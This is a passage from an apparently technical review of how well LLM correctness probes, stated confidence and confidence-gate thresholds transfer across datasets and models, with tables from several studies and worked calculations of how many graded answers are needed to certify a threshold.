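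| Answering model (Qwen3-32B) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Dataset (TriviaQA) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.023 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the ability to predict correctness transfers better across model families than across datasets. The table supports this for calibration but not for ranking, which transferred fully across both. On TriviaQA, the general predictor ranked answers as well as one trained on that dataset, but its scores no longer matched the share of correct answers.

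Rescaling can fix that kind of failure. Xiao and colleagues fitted a smooth curve mapping old scores to new ones, using 5% of the TriviaQA data, or about 700 graded answers. The calibration error fell from 0.105 to 0.031, while the AUROC stayed at 0.90. The predictor's accuracy at classifying answers as right or wrong rose from 82.8% to 84.4%, the same as the specific predictor's. The same procedure would not have helped the TruthfulQA probe on SciQ, because its scores barely ranked right answers above wrong ones.

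The TriviaQA figures appear to be for answers by Llama 3.1 8B, one of the eight models in the training data. If so, only the dataset was new, and the result does not show what happens when the answering model is new too. MMLU and TriviaQA also both largely test factual knowledge, so this was an easier transfer than one from recall to mathematics.

The general predictor probably transfers because it can draw on its own knowledge of the subject. In a separate experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict each other's correctness as well as their own. Qwen, which is better at MMLU, predicted both models' correctness more accurately. Its advantage disappeared when the predictors saw only the questions. Knowing the right answer therefore helped with prediction, but a model trained to judge its own answers had no special insight into them. The 2026 conference version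 of *Generalized Correctness Models* limits this conclusion to "several settings" and adds tests on Spider, a benchmark of database queries.

Text is also a common format across models, while hidden states are not. Cho and colleagues applied a probe trained on GPT-2 to GPT-2-Medium and got an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2-Medium itself. Applying the GPT-2-Medium probe to GPT-2 gave 0.50, and transfer between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B gave 0.44 to 0.48. An operator who replaces the answering model would have to retrain a hidden-state probe, but could perhaps keep a predictor that works on text.

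### Possible causes of lost ranking

A probe can learn features that happen to accompany correct answers in one dataset, such as typical wording or length. Cho and colleagues trained two probes for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, one using all 3,584 numbers in the hidden state and the other restricted to five directions. The restricted probe had a higher AUROC than the full one on SciQ (0.64 versus 0.50), CommonsenseQA (0.61 versus 0.47) and FEVER (0.79 versus 0.69). The full probe had evidently learned more features that applied only to TruthfulQA.

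HaluEval may contain a particularly strong cue of this kind. Probes trained on the hidden states of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reach 0.98 on HaluEval but only 0.58 on SciQ and 0.55 on CommonsenseQA. GPT-2 is unlikely to store that much more information about HaluEval's questions, so the correct and made-up answers in HaluEval probably differ in some easily detected way that has little to do with truth. If the made-up answers resemble correct ones in TruthfulQA, for example in how fully they are written out, that would also explain the reversal. Cho and colleagues found that length alone predicts correctness poorly (0.54) in their main data, but this would need to be checked separately on HaluEval.

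Moran and Whiting designed their classifiers to use only surface features, so the classifiers' failure to transfer is less surprising. A classifier given only features of the question, such as its length and reading level, had an AUROC of 0.66 for Gemini Flash on LegalBench but 0.50 for GPT-4o on SQuAD. The wording of a legal question may reveal which task it belongs to, and some tasks are harder than others, but that information is useless on SQuAD. Moran and Whiting are unclear about which cues change meaning. They say in one passage that longer reasoning predicts a wrong answer on every benchmark, and in another that the effect of length changes sign between domains.

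Surface cues learned from a source dataset cannot be the whole explanation, because signals that require no training also fail. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether a given answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. With the same prompt template, the AUROC was 0.95 on SciQ and 0.93 on both FEVER and CommonsenseQA, but 0.48 on TruthfulQA. The datasets differ in the kind of error they contain, and a model that shares one of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA will confidently endorse it.

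In another comparison in the same paper, this signal scores 0.64 on TruthfulQA for the same model, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Semantic entropy also does little better than guessing on TruthfulQA, at 0.58. It relies on asking the same question repeatedly, which cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. A probe trained on TruthfulQA does much better, so the hidden states contain information about these errors that the model's stated judgement does not reflect.

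The kind of wrong answer used in training could also explain why the TruthfulQA probes transfer badly. A probe trained to separate true statements from popular misconceptions may have learned to detect popularity as much as truth. Most wrong answers in SciQ are not popular beliefs, so detecting popularity would not help there. Researchers could test this by training a probe on TruthfulQA questions with ordinary wrong answers instead of misconceptions.

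A signal can also come from a different process in each domain. Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models often solved a mathematics problem when asked only whether they could solve it. The models' confidence then reflected the result of an attempt, whereas on factual questions it was closer to a guess about difficulty. A "yes" is therefore stronger evidence for mathematics problems than for factual questions.

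The evidence that answer format causes the loss is weaker. Cho and colleagues point out that HaluEval includes a passage with each question, unlike TruthfulQA. But for five of the six models, the TruthfulQA probes transfer better to FEVER, which consists of claims instead of questions, than to SciQ. Xiao and colleagues' predictor kept its ability to rank answers when the questions changed from multiple-choice to open-ended, although the models wrote free-form responses to both. A shared format is not enough to preserve ranking, since Bouchard and colleagues saw AUROC fall between two sets of long answers with the same format.

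By contrast, the Alves and Vermeersch probe mostly kept its ability to rank answers on six new datasets that shared its format. Each of these comparisons either changes both the questions and the format or keeps both similar. Testing the same questions in two formats would isolate the effect of format.

Mixed-up labels would also produce an AUROC below 0.5. Datasets for detecting errors often label a wrong answer 1, while those for predicting correctness label a correct answer 1. If someone combines the two without converting the labels, a signal with an AUROC of 0.80 will appear to have 0.20. Both conventions can occur within one paper, as when Cho and colleagues define a correct answer as 1 but associate positive correlations with incorrect answers in a side analysis of GPT-2.

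This does not show that the HaluEval labels were wrong. The new probe's high AUROC can't show whether they were, because a new probe learns whichever labels it gets. If the labels were mixed up, correcting them would raise GPT-2-Medium's transferred AUROC to 0.78, higher than the 0.75 it had on TruthfulQA itself, even though the same probe barely beats guessing on SciQ and CommonsenseQA. That pattern would be odd for a signal of truth, so a surface cue is more likely. Reading a few labelled examples by hand can quickly rule out a mix-up before looking for other causes.

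Rule-based flags can become uninformative for similar reasons. In text-to-SQL, where a model turns questions into database queries, an empty result can indicate a faulty query, but not if many questions correctly return no records.

### Training on several datasets

If a probe learns features peculiar to one dataset, training it on several should help, because only features that the datasets share will be useful on all of them. Researchers check this by training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out. A random split of the pooled questions would be too easy a test, because every dataset would appear in training.

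Cho and colleagues did this with TruthfulQA, SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, training on three datasets and testing on the fourth. The next table gives AUROCs averaged over SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER as targets. The final column is calculated from their separate results for probes trained on each target dataset. Those probes used eight directions instead of five.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on the three other datasets | Trained on the target |
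|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

For the five larger models, joint training restores much of the lost ability to rank answers, without any graded answers from the target. For Qwen2-7B, it works nearly as well as training on the target. Kamath and colleagues saw a similar benefit with their error classifier.

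The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. For Qwen2-1.5B, the separate results on FEVER, SciQ and CommonsenseQA average 0.65, not 0.53. Using that average would reduce the gain from 32 points to 20. Mistral-7B's transfer results varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.20, so its starting value of 0.39 may not be a real reversal.

The GPT-2 models gained almost nothing, although probes trained directly on the targets show that the models' hidden states contain some information about correctness. Cho and colleagues cannot tell whether this is due to size or training, because all their models with fewer than a billion parameters are base models, while all the larger ones were also trained to follow instructions.

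It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from variety in the training data. SciQ and CommonsenseQA both began as multiple-choice tests, so when one is the target, the training data still includes a similar test. A probe trained on CommonsenseQA alone might rank SciQ answers nearly as well as the joint probe does. Training on MMLU may have given Xiao and colleagues' predictor a similar advantage, because that single exam covers many subjects and so already has much of the variety that joint training is meant to provide.

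Cho and colleagues excluded HaluEval, the one dataset on which the original probes were clearly reversed, from these averages because its structure is so different. The improvement therefore comes from datasets on which the original probes were mostly weak. An operator whose new material differs as much from the training data as HaluEval does from TruthfulQA would still need graded answers to find out whether high scores indicate correct or wrong answers.

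## Surveys of whether confidence follows difficulty

A trained probe can learn cues specific to its source data. A model's stated confidence isn't fitted to a particular benchmark, so it might be easier to use across domains. If confidence fell as fast as accuracy when tasks got harder, a company could use one threshold everywhere. An 80% threshold would accept fewer answers in a hard domain, but on average at least 80% of those it accepted would be correct. Using one threshold this way requires calibration in every domain. Comparing average confidence with accuracy is a quick way to find large calibration errors.

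Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) report such a failure for GPT-4o in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On SciQ, the model answered 96.9% of questions correctly, with an average confidence of 92.0%. On LSAT-AR, a set of logic puzzles from the US law-school admission test, it answered 36.1% correctly, with an average confidence of 85.6%. Accuracy was 61 points lower on LSAT-AR, but confidence was only 6 points lower. If every answer had the average confidence for its benchmark, the gate at 80% would accept every answer on both, with an error rate of 3% on SciQ and 64% on LSAT-AR.

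### Eleven models and six question sets

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues asked 11 models for answers and the probability that each answer was correct. The next table shows averages over the models, calculated from the published results.

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science, multiple choice) | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% |
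| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval (predicting age at death) | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52% | 69% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. Michael and colleagues report overall averages of 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. Weighting the published results by the number of questions gives 81% and 72%. The gap is nine points either way, but a different mix of easy and hard questions would change it.

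HaluEval doesn't really belong in a ranking by difficulty, because the models judged answers that the researchers supplied. About half of those answers were deliberately false, so "accuracy" is the share of true answers and is the same for every model.

The LSAT-AR averages combine two different groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered at least 95% of the questions correctly, and their confidence averaged 94%. The other seven models averaged 37% correct, with an average confidence of 78%. Difficulty therefore depends on the model as well as the questions, and a threshold that works for one model can fail for another on the same benchmark. These figures cover 86 of the original 230 questions, because the analysis kept only those that all 11 models had answered in a usable form.

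Michael and colleagues call the comparison between easy and hard sets post hoc, so the registration adds little to its credibility. Part of the pattern also follows from arithmetic, because a model that answers 97% of questions correctly can be overconfident by at most three points but underconfident by far more.

LifeEval varies difficulty directly. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability. Between the one-year and 20-year ranges, average confidence rose 46 percentage points, from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the average actual probability rose 82 points, from 9.6% to 92.0%.

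Michael and colleagues also calculated how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. For a model that guesses as well as possible, a slope of 0 means confidence follows difficulty fully, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't change with difficulty at all. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six. It was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 and almost exactly 1 for Claude Haiku 3.

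DeepSeek-R1 may have done well partly because it had memorized the life tables. A judge model found strong evidence of specific table values in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. But it found such evidence in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers, and that model's slope was still only 0.18.

The non-reasoning models also gave their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91% of their LifeEval answers, so raising a threshold from 80% to 81% could withhold many answers at once.

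### Good calibration on one benchmark

A model can be well calibrated on one benchmark without adjusting its confidence to difficulty. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions without options) and AIME (competition mathematics). The next table shows accuracy, then expected calibration error, for five of the models.

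| Model | MedQA | SimpleQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3%, 3.5% | 21.4%, 70.5% | 11.7%, 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1%, 2.6% | 29.9%, 52.7% | 66.7%, 17.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91.0%, 2.6% | 12.0%, 58.5% | 75.0%, 7.2% |
| Mistral Large | 75.3%, 11.1% | 28.7%, 64.2% | 43.3%, 44.0% |
| Phi-4 | 80.8%, 14.2% | 8.5%, 84.1% | 15.0%, 84.7% |

Wu and colleagues class six models as frontier or large. All of these except Mistral Large had errors between 2.6% and 5.9% on MedQA. On SimpleQA, all 12 models had errors between 49.0% and 84.2%.

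If a model is overconfident at every confidence score, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, GPT-4o's confidence averaged about 92% on SimpleQA and 86% on AIME. On MedQA, it must have averaged between 88% and 95%. GPT-4o was therefore about equally confident on all three benchmarks, but its accuracy was close to its confidence only on MedQA.

The measure after which the paper is named, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), estimates how useful confidence is to operators with different thresholds. At a threshold *t*, an accepted correct answer earns 1, an accepted wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), and a withheld answer earns nothing. Accepting an answer then breaks even when its chance of being correct is exactly *t*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, an answer with confidence *s* earns

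*s* if it is correct, and *s* + ln(1 − *s*) if it is wrong.

At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.9 and a wrong one loses 1.4. At 0.99, a wrong answer loses 3.6. A model that withholds every answer scores zero, and all 12 models scored below zero on SimpleQA. On MedQA, GPT-4o scored 0.70, the same as if it had given every answer a confidence of 0.913.

The prompt also affects the result. Wu and colleagues asked five models for three candidate answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer with a confidence. BAS on SimpleQA rose for all five, from −2.97 to −0.25 for Llama 3.3, while accuracy was largely unchanged. A threshold tuned with one prompt may therefore fail with another, even on the same questions.

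They also recalibrated five models' confidence scores using graded SimpleQA answers. Calibration errors fell to between 1.5% and 6.0%, but BAS rose only to between 0.00 and 0.03. Assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have given about the same BAS, so the recalibrated scores were hardly more useful than the base rate.

### Confidence in words

Models can also express confidence in phrases such as "fairly certain". *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) measured how often answers containing each phrase were correct, using seven models and seven datasets. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers, of which 20 (65%) were correct.

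When Liu and colleagues used these measured accuracies as confidence scores for new answers from the same dataset, the average calibration error was 8.2%. On other datasets it was 17.7%, slightly worse than the 16.6% they got by asking the models for a confidence score.

The accuracy of answers given with a particular confidence phrase largely followed the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. The correlation would be close to zero if models used confident phrases less often on hard datasets, so that each phrase kept its meaning. Accuracy also depended more on the dataset than on the phrase. Among phrases that appeared at least 100 times, the accuracy of a single phrase varied across datasets by 24% of its mean, while accuracy varied by 12% between phrases within a dataset.

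Even the order of the phrases varied between datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21. A gate that accepted only the most reliable phrases on one dataset might therefore accept the wrong ones on another. Chance explains some of this variation, since 31 answers leave a margin of error of about 17 points. But the correlation was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues raised the minimum number of appearances from 10 to 100.

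### Other differences between benchmarks

Surveys like these cannot show that difficulty causes overconfidence, because the benchmarks differ in many other ways. MedQA lists the possible answers and SimpleQA doesn't, and the two test different knowledge. SciQ is an old public dataset, so models may have seen its answers in training.

The way of asking for confidence can differ too. For SciQ and SAT-EN, Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option, summing to 1. A model that gives 3% to each of three wrong options can give at most 91% to the right one. For BoolQ, they asked for a single number. The format may explain some of the underconfidence on the two easiest sets, especially since asking for several candidates also lowered confidence in Wu and colleagues' experiments. It can't explain the LifeEval result, because those prompts differ only in the person described and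 the width of the range. LifeEval is thus the best evidence that difficulty itself matters, although it covers just one unusual task.

A change in the base rate alone would also produce overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones. In the contract example, the signal becomes 21 points overconfident when the base rate falls to 40%, and would become 14 points underconfident if the base rate rose to 90%.

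GPT-4o's averages fit this explanation. If its correct answers averaged 92% confidence and its wrong ones 82% on both SciQ and LSAT-AR, its overall averages would match those Michael and colleagues observed. But the averages alone cannot show whether the score distributions stayed the same.

### Two small tests of confidence gates

In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) concludes that sending answers to a human reviewer when stated confidence is below 80 would never catch Gemini 2.5 Flash's wrong answers. This conclusion rests on 12 factual questions. The model gave a confidence of 100 on 11 of them and 95 on the other, so no answer would have been sent for review. The automatic grader marked four answers wrong, but only two were real errors. The other two were correct answers that the grader failed to match, such as "Lord Ismay" for "Hastings Ismay".

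The larger survey supports the same concern. On 2,503 BoolQ questions, Michael and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average confidence of 99.3% and an accuracy of 84.5%. With an average that high, at most 3.5% of the answers could have had confidence below 80%. Even if all of those were wrong, the 80% gate would still have accepted more than three-quarters of the model's wrong answers.

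Some models do tend to report higher confidence when they are correct. On Oliveira's 12 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence averaged about 92 when it was correct and 79 when it was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to be more confident in its correct answers on a separate set of 24 questions.

*Does Confidence-Gating Work?*, a study summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Confidence was a useful signal on structured question-answering tasks but had little value on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks. The study is weaker evidence than the larger surveys because it covers only two models and four benchmarks. It presents the difference between domains as more reliable than its exact estimates.

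*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also reports overconfidence on programming tasks. Agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished attempts at 100 tasks and predicted an average success rate of 73%, while the actual rate was 35%. Most thresholds tuned on easier tasks would fail with an error that large. But the two averages don't show whether the agents gave higher estimates to successful attempts than to failed ones.

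## Experiments that reset or certify a threshold on the new domain

When an old threshold fails on new questions, the operator can set another one using data from the new domain. How much data this takes depends on what the threshold has to guarantee.

Coverage, the share of problems a model answers, is the easiest thing to control. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate whether a model's solution to a maths problem will be correct, using only what the model has written so far. The model gives up if the estimate falls below a threshold, which they set on held-out problems so that the model would give up on a chosen share. On further data, the actual share differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average, so sampling error is small when the data come from the same source.

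However, such a threshold is a percentile of the scores and doesn't control accuracy. With thresholds that made the model Phi-3 give up on 90% of problems, 99% of its remaining answers were correct on GSM8K (grade-school maths) but only 64% on OlympiadBench (competition maths). A probe trained on either benchmark also ranked solutions well on the other, but an operator who wants to limit errors on the second benchmark still has to find out how often the accepted answers are wrong.

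### How many graded answers a certificate takes

Suppose an operator wants to be 90% confident that at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong. They grade a random sample of *n* accepted answers from the new domain and find *k* errors. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound is the error rate *p* at which finding *k* or fewer errors has a 10% probability. The threshold passes if this bound is 5% or less.

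With no errors, the condition is (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.10. Since 0.95⁴⁴ is 0.105 and 0.95⁴⁵ is 0.099, the operator needs 45 accepted answers without an error. One error adds a term for the *n* places where it could occur:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.10

At *p* = 5%, this takes 77 answers. The next table continues the calculation and adds the chance that a good gate, with a true error rate of 2%, would pass.

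| Errors allowed | Accepted answers to grade | Chance that a gate with 2% errors passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 40% |
| 1 | 77 | 54% |
| 2 | 105 | 65% |
| 3 | 132 | 73% |
| 4 | 158 | 79% |
| 5 | 184 | 83% |

The minimum is therefore 45 graded answers, but a gate that easily meets the limit would still fail that test more often than not. The operator also has to choose a row before grading starts. If the operator graded 45 answers, found an error and then continued to 77, a bad gate would have a second chance to pass.

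In the contract example, the gate at 0.75 accepted 64 answers, of which 8 were wrong. The observed error rate of 12.5% was within the company's limit of 15%, but the 90% upper bound was 19.5%, so the company could not certify the gate. With 64 accepted answers, certification would have required five or fewer errors.

If the threshold is already fixed, only accepted answers need grading. A gate with 20% coverage would need about 225 questions to produce 45 accepted answers, but staff would not have to grade the other 180.

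### The extra cost of searching

These numbers apply to a single threshold chosen before grading. An operator who wants the lowest threshold that passes has to test several, and each test is another chance to accept a bad one. If ten bad thresholds each had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 65%. In practice the tests aren't independent, because an answer accepted at 0.9 is also accepted at 0.8, so the risk is smaller but can still exceed 10%.

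The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 10% among the thresholds. With ten thresholds, each gets 1%, and the minimum rises from 45 error-free answers to 90. With a hundred, it rises to 135.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this correction with fixed-sequence testing. It uses half of the graded answers to propose up to eight thresholds, then tests them on the other half, from strictest to most lenient. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. This procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most 10%.

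Testing the strictest threshold first can end the search too early, because that threshold accepts the fewest answers and may not have enough to pass. In one of the six runs with Qwen models, this threshold failed and ended the search, although later thresholds would have passed. In four other runs, no threshold passed at the 5% limit. Each run had 400 graded answers for the tests, but only one run succeeded, with a gate that accepted 17% of source answers.

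### From MMLU-Pro to ARC

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of setting a threshold for a new benchmark. The source was MMLU-Pro, with ten-option questions on many subjects, and the target was ARC-Challenge, with mostly four-option science questions. They used the probability of the chosen option as the score and required 95% confidence that at most 10% of accepted answers were wrong.

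The next table shows coverage on ARC for Llama 3.1 8B. The "weighted" results give some source answers more weight than others to match the target, and the "pooled" results combine source and target answers.

| Graded ARC answers | Source only | Weighted | Target only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 38% | 0% | 29% |
| 25 | 29% | 38% | 0% | 33% |
| 50 | 29% | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 29% | 38% | 56% | 36% |
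| 250 | 29% | 38% | 68% | 39% |
| 500 | 29% | 38% | 70% | 42% |

The zeros under "target only" follow from the binomial bound. Certifying a 10% error limit with 95% confidence requires at least 29 accepted answers with no errors, so 25 graded answers can never be enough. With 50, the gate passes only if most of them are accepted and almost all of the accepted answers are correct.

The threshold set on MMLU-Pro was too strict for ARC, because Llama was much more accurate on ARC. Pooling answers from both datasets helped when there were few ARC answers. With 100 or more, it did worse than using the ARC answers alone, because the harder MMLU-Pro questions kept the threshold high. Pooled data alone also can't certify a threshold for ARC, because the bound applies to the mixture of the two datasets.

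Moving from easy to hard questions is more dangerous. When Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B on easy ARC questions and applied it to hard ones, 23% of accepted answers were wrong. (They used another model's confidence to decide which questions were hard.)

For Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, the MMLU-Pro threshold accepted no answers on ARC. The method had also accepted none of their answers on MMLU-Pro, where both models got more than 56% of questions wrong, so there was no working threshold to transfer. Salem and colleagues instead see the ARC result as a sign of a larger shift in the scores.

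They also tried to move thresholds from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, and no method accepted any answers. They attribute this to differences between the datasets, but that can't be the only cause, because the target-only method doesn't use Natural Questions and it failed too, even with 500 graded TriviaQA answers. The models may have made too many errors on TriviaQA, the score may have ranked the answers poorly, or the grading may have rejected correct answers.

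Certification was not fully reliable even within ARC. When calibration and test questions came from random halves of the benchmark, the error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials, although the method is supposed to allow this in only 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sets, but the exact bound is valid at any sample size. One likely cause is that they test 100 thresholds and pick the most lenient one that passes, without correcting for the number tested. Another is noise in the test half, where the observed error rate can exceed 10% even if the true rate is lower. The difference between the error rates of two equal halves varies about 1.4 times as much as the error rate of one half, so a threshold whose 95% bound is exactly 10% would seem to exceed that limit in about 12% of trials, even if the certificate were sound.

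Grading mistakes also reduce the coverage that can be certified. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, coverage for Qwen3-4B on ARC fell from 85% to 57%. With 10% flipped, it fell to 8.5%, because even a gate that accepted no wrong answers would then appear to have an error rate of about 10%.

Changing the prompt can make recalibration necessary even when the questions stay the same. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, 20% of the answers that passed its old threshold were wrong. A new threshold reduced this error rate to 7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%. For Llama and Gemma, the same prompt change made the old threshold too strict, and recalibration raised coverage by about 11 points.

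Their main proposal is to certify separate thresholds for groups of questions, such as easy and hard ones, so that a change in the mix does less harm. On ARC, none of 500 trials for Qwen3-4B broke the overall limit, but the method accepted 48% of answers, compared with 85% for a single threshold. A single threshold strict enough to accept only 48% protected the worst group equally well, so most of the benefit came from accepting fewer answers.

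### When the number of options changes

Saeed and colleagues studied models that choose from a list, such as one that assigns a customer's message to one of 77 categories. They set thresholds using four source tasks, sometimes adding two other datasets to simulate a change of domain, and tested them on nine altered or new datasets. Three training runs give 27 tests for each model, although the runs share the same test questions.

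The next table shows how many tests exceeded a 10% error limit, the average coverage, and the average error rate among accepted answers. The learned score predicts errors from features including the highest option probability, its lead over the second-highest, and the number of options.

| Score | Data for setting the threshold | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability | Source and practice, pooled | 15 of 27 (43%, 16.0%) | 5 of 27 (56%, 7.7%) |
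| Learned score | Source and practice, pooled | 5 of 27 (38%, 6.4%) | 3 of 27 (56%, 4.8%) |
| Learned score | Source only | 4 of 27 (35%, 5.3%) | 6 of 27 (61%, 6.6%) |
| Learned score | Stricter of separate source and practice thresholds | 3 of 27 (35%, 5.2%) | 2 of 27 (52%, 3.6%) |
| Conformal sets with one option | Source and practice, pooled | 14 of 27 (54%, 24.5%) | 9 of 27 (74%, 12.1%) |

The conformal sets did badly because their guarantee covers how often a set contains the right option, but the gate accepts only sets with a single option. Taking the stricter of two thresholds worked best, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation.

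The learned score ranked answers no better than the highest probability did, and for the smaller model both had an AUROC of about 0.75. Saeed and colleagues suggest that one threshold on the highest probability fails because the number of options varies widely between tasks. On the same customer messages, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 81% with 5 options to 19% with all 77. The model was also overconfident on long lists, so a high probability there was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than on a yes-or-no question.

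The number of options can help with this even though it doesn't improve the ranking. If every question in a dataset has the same number of options, including that number shifts the log-odds of every score by the same amount, which is equivalent to moving the threshold for that dataset. This explanation is plausible but untested. To test it, Saeed and colleagues would need to remove the number of options from the learned score and change nothing else. The learned score's advantage also did not extend to Phi-4-mini, which they tested without further training. On that model, the learned score broke the limit in two of nine tests, while the highest probability never did.

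The failures were concentrated in certain settings. In simulated streams of questions from one training run, the pooled threshold on the learned score accepted nothing from the 77-category dataset or from a set of financial tweets. Error rates were low, between 5% and 9%, on news articles with an unusual mix of topics. Saeed and colleagues call this a class-prior shift, but it changes how common each topic is and may not change the share of correct answers. On MMLU, 27% of the smaller model's accepted answers were wrong, as were 16% of the larger model's. Switching to a stricter threshold after an automatic alarm lowered these rates to 10% and 12.5%.

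They also trained the models further on some of the new datasets, then set a new threshold for each using 160 graded answers. On customer requests that often fitted none of the listed categories, the old pooled threshold accepted no answers even after this training. The new threshold accepted 45% of the smaller model's answers and 67% of the larger model's, with error rates of 4.5% and 3.5%. On the financial tweets, however, the new threshold accepted only about five of the smaller model's answers, two of them wrong, and about 22 of the larger model's, six of them wrong.

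### Recalibration without grades

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use agreement between answers in place of grades. They sample two answers to each calibration question and record whether they match. One match is weak evidence about a single question, but the average over many questions with similar scores estimates how often the model would repeat its answer. They fit a rising step function that converts scores into this rate. After that, the method needs only one answer to each new question.

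They applied the method to token probabilities and to a score learned from hidden states. The next table gives average calibration errors. "Same" means the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, and "new" means they came from different datasets. The last row uses 100 extra samples per test question.

| Score | Maths, same | Maths, new | Factual, same | Factual, new | New languages |
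|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, unadjusted | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Token probability, adjusted | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Learned score, adjusted | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The adjustments transferred well between groups of languages but poorly between maths datasets, where the adjusted token probabilities were worse than the unadjusted ones. The relationship between token probability and agreement had evidently changed. The calibration needs no grades, so an operator can avoid this problem by repeating it on questions from the target. The "same" columns show the results to expect from doing so.

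But a model that repeats the same wrong answer will look reliable, because agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. On factual questions, even 100 samples left a calibration error of 0.14, while a version of the method trained on graded answers reached 0.06. Zollo and colleagues prove that their scores become calibrated to agreement as the calibration set grows. The proof doesn't cover correctness, or cases where the calibration and target questions come from different distributions. Their tests under domain shift measure average calibration, which doesn't determine the error rate at a fixed threshold.

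### What data each repair needs

An operator's choice of repair depends partly on which data are available.

| Repair | Data from the target | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Certify one fixed threshold | At least 45 graded accepted answers for a 5% limit, preferably 150 or more | Later answers differ from the graded ones |
| Choose a new threshold | Graded answers across the range of scores, often several hundred | Later answers differ, or the search has no correction |
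| Correct for the base rate | A graded random sample, or ungraded scores | Correct or wrong answers have new score distributions |
| Weight the source answers | Ungraded questions | The same kind of question and score now imply a different chance of being correct |
| Recalibrate by agreement | Two answers each to a few hundred ungraded questions | The model repeats its mistakes |

Choosing a new threshold requires the fewest assumptions but the most grading. Llama's coverage on ARC was still rising as the number of graded answers increased from 100 to 250. Rescaling a score can take a similar amount of grading. Xiao and colleagues used roughly 700 graded answers to do this on TriviaQA.

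Correcting for the base rate saves almost no grading when the operator only needs to check one threshold. Grading 100 answers estimates the base rate to within about five percentage points. In the contract example, after the base rate falls to 40%, that uncertainty becomes 4.5 points in the predicted accuracy of accepted answers. Grading 100 accepted answers instead would measure their accuracy directly, with a standard error of 4.7 points and no assumption about the score distributions. The correction becomes useful when the operator wants to predict accuracy at many thresholds from one small sample, or has only ungraded scores.

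None of these four studies tested a base-rate correction, and Saeed and colleagues leave it to future work. The evidence from Alves and Vermeersch is mixed, because a prediction from the base rate alone was close to their pooled result but seven points off on the biomedical questions.

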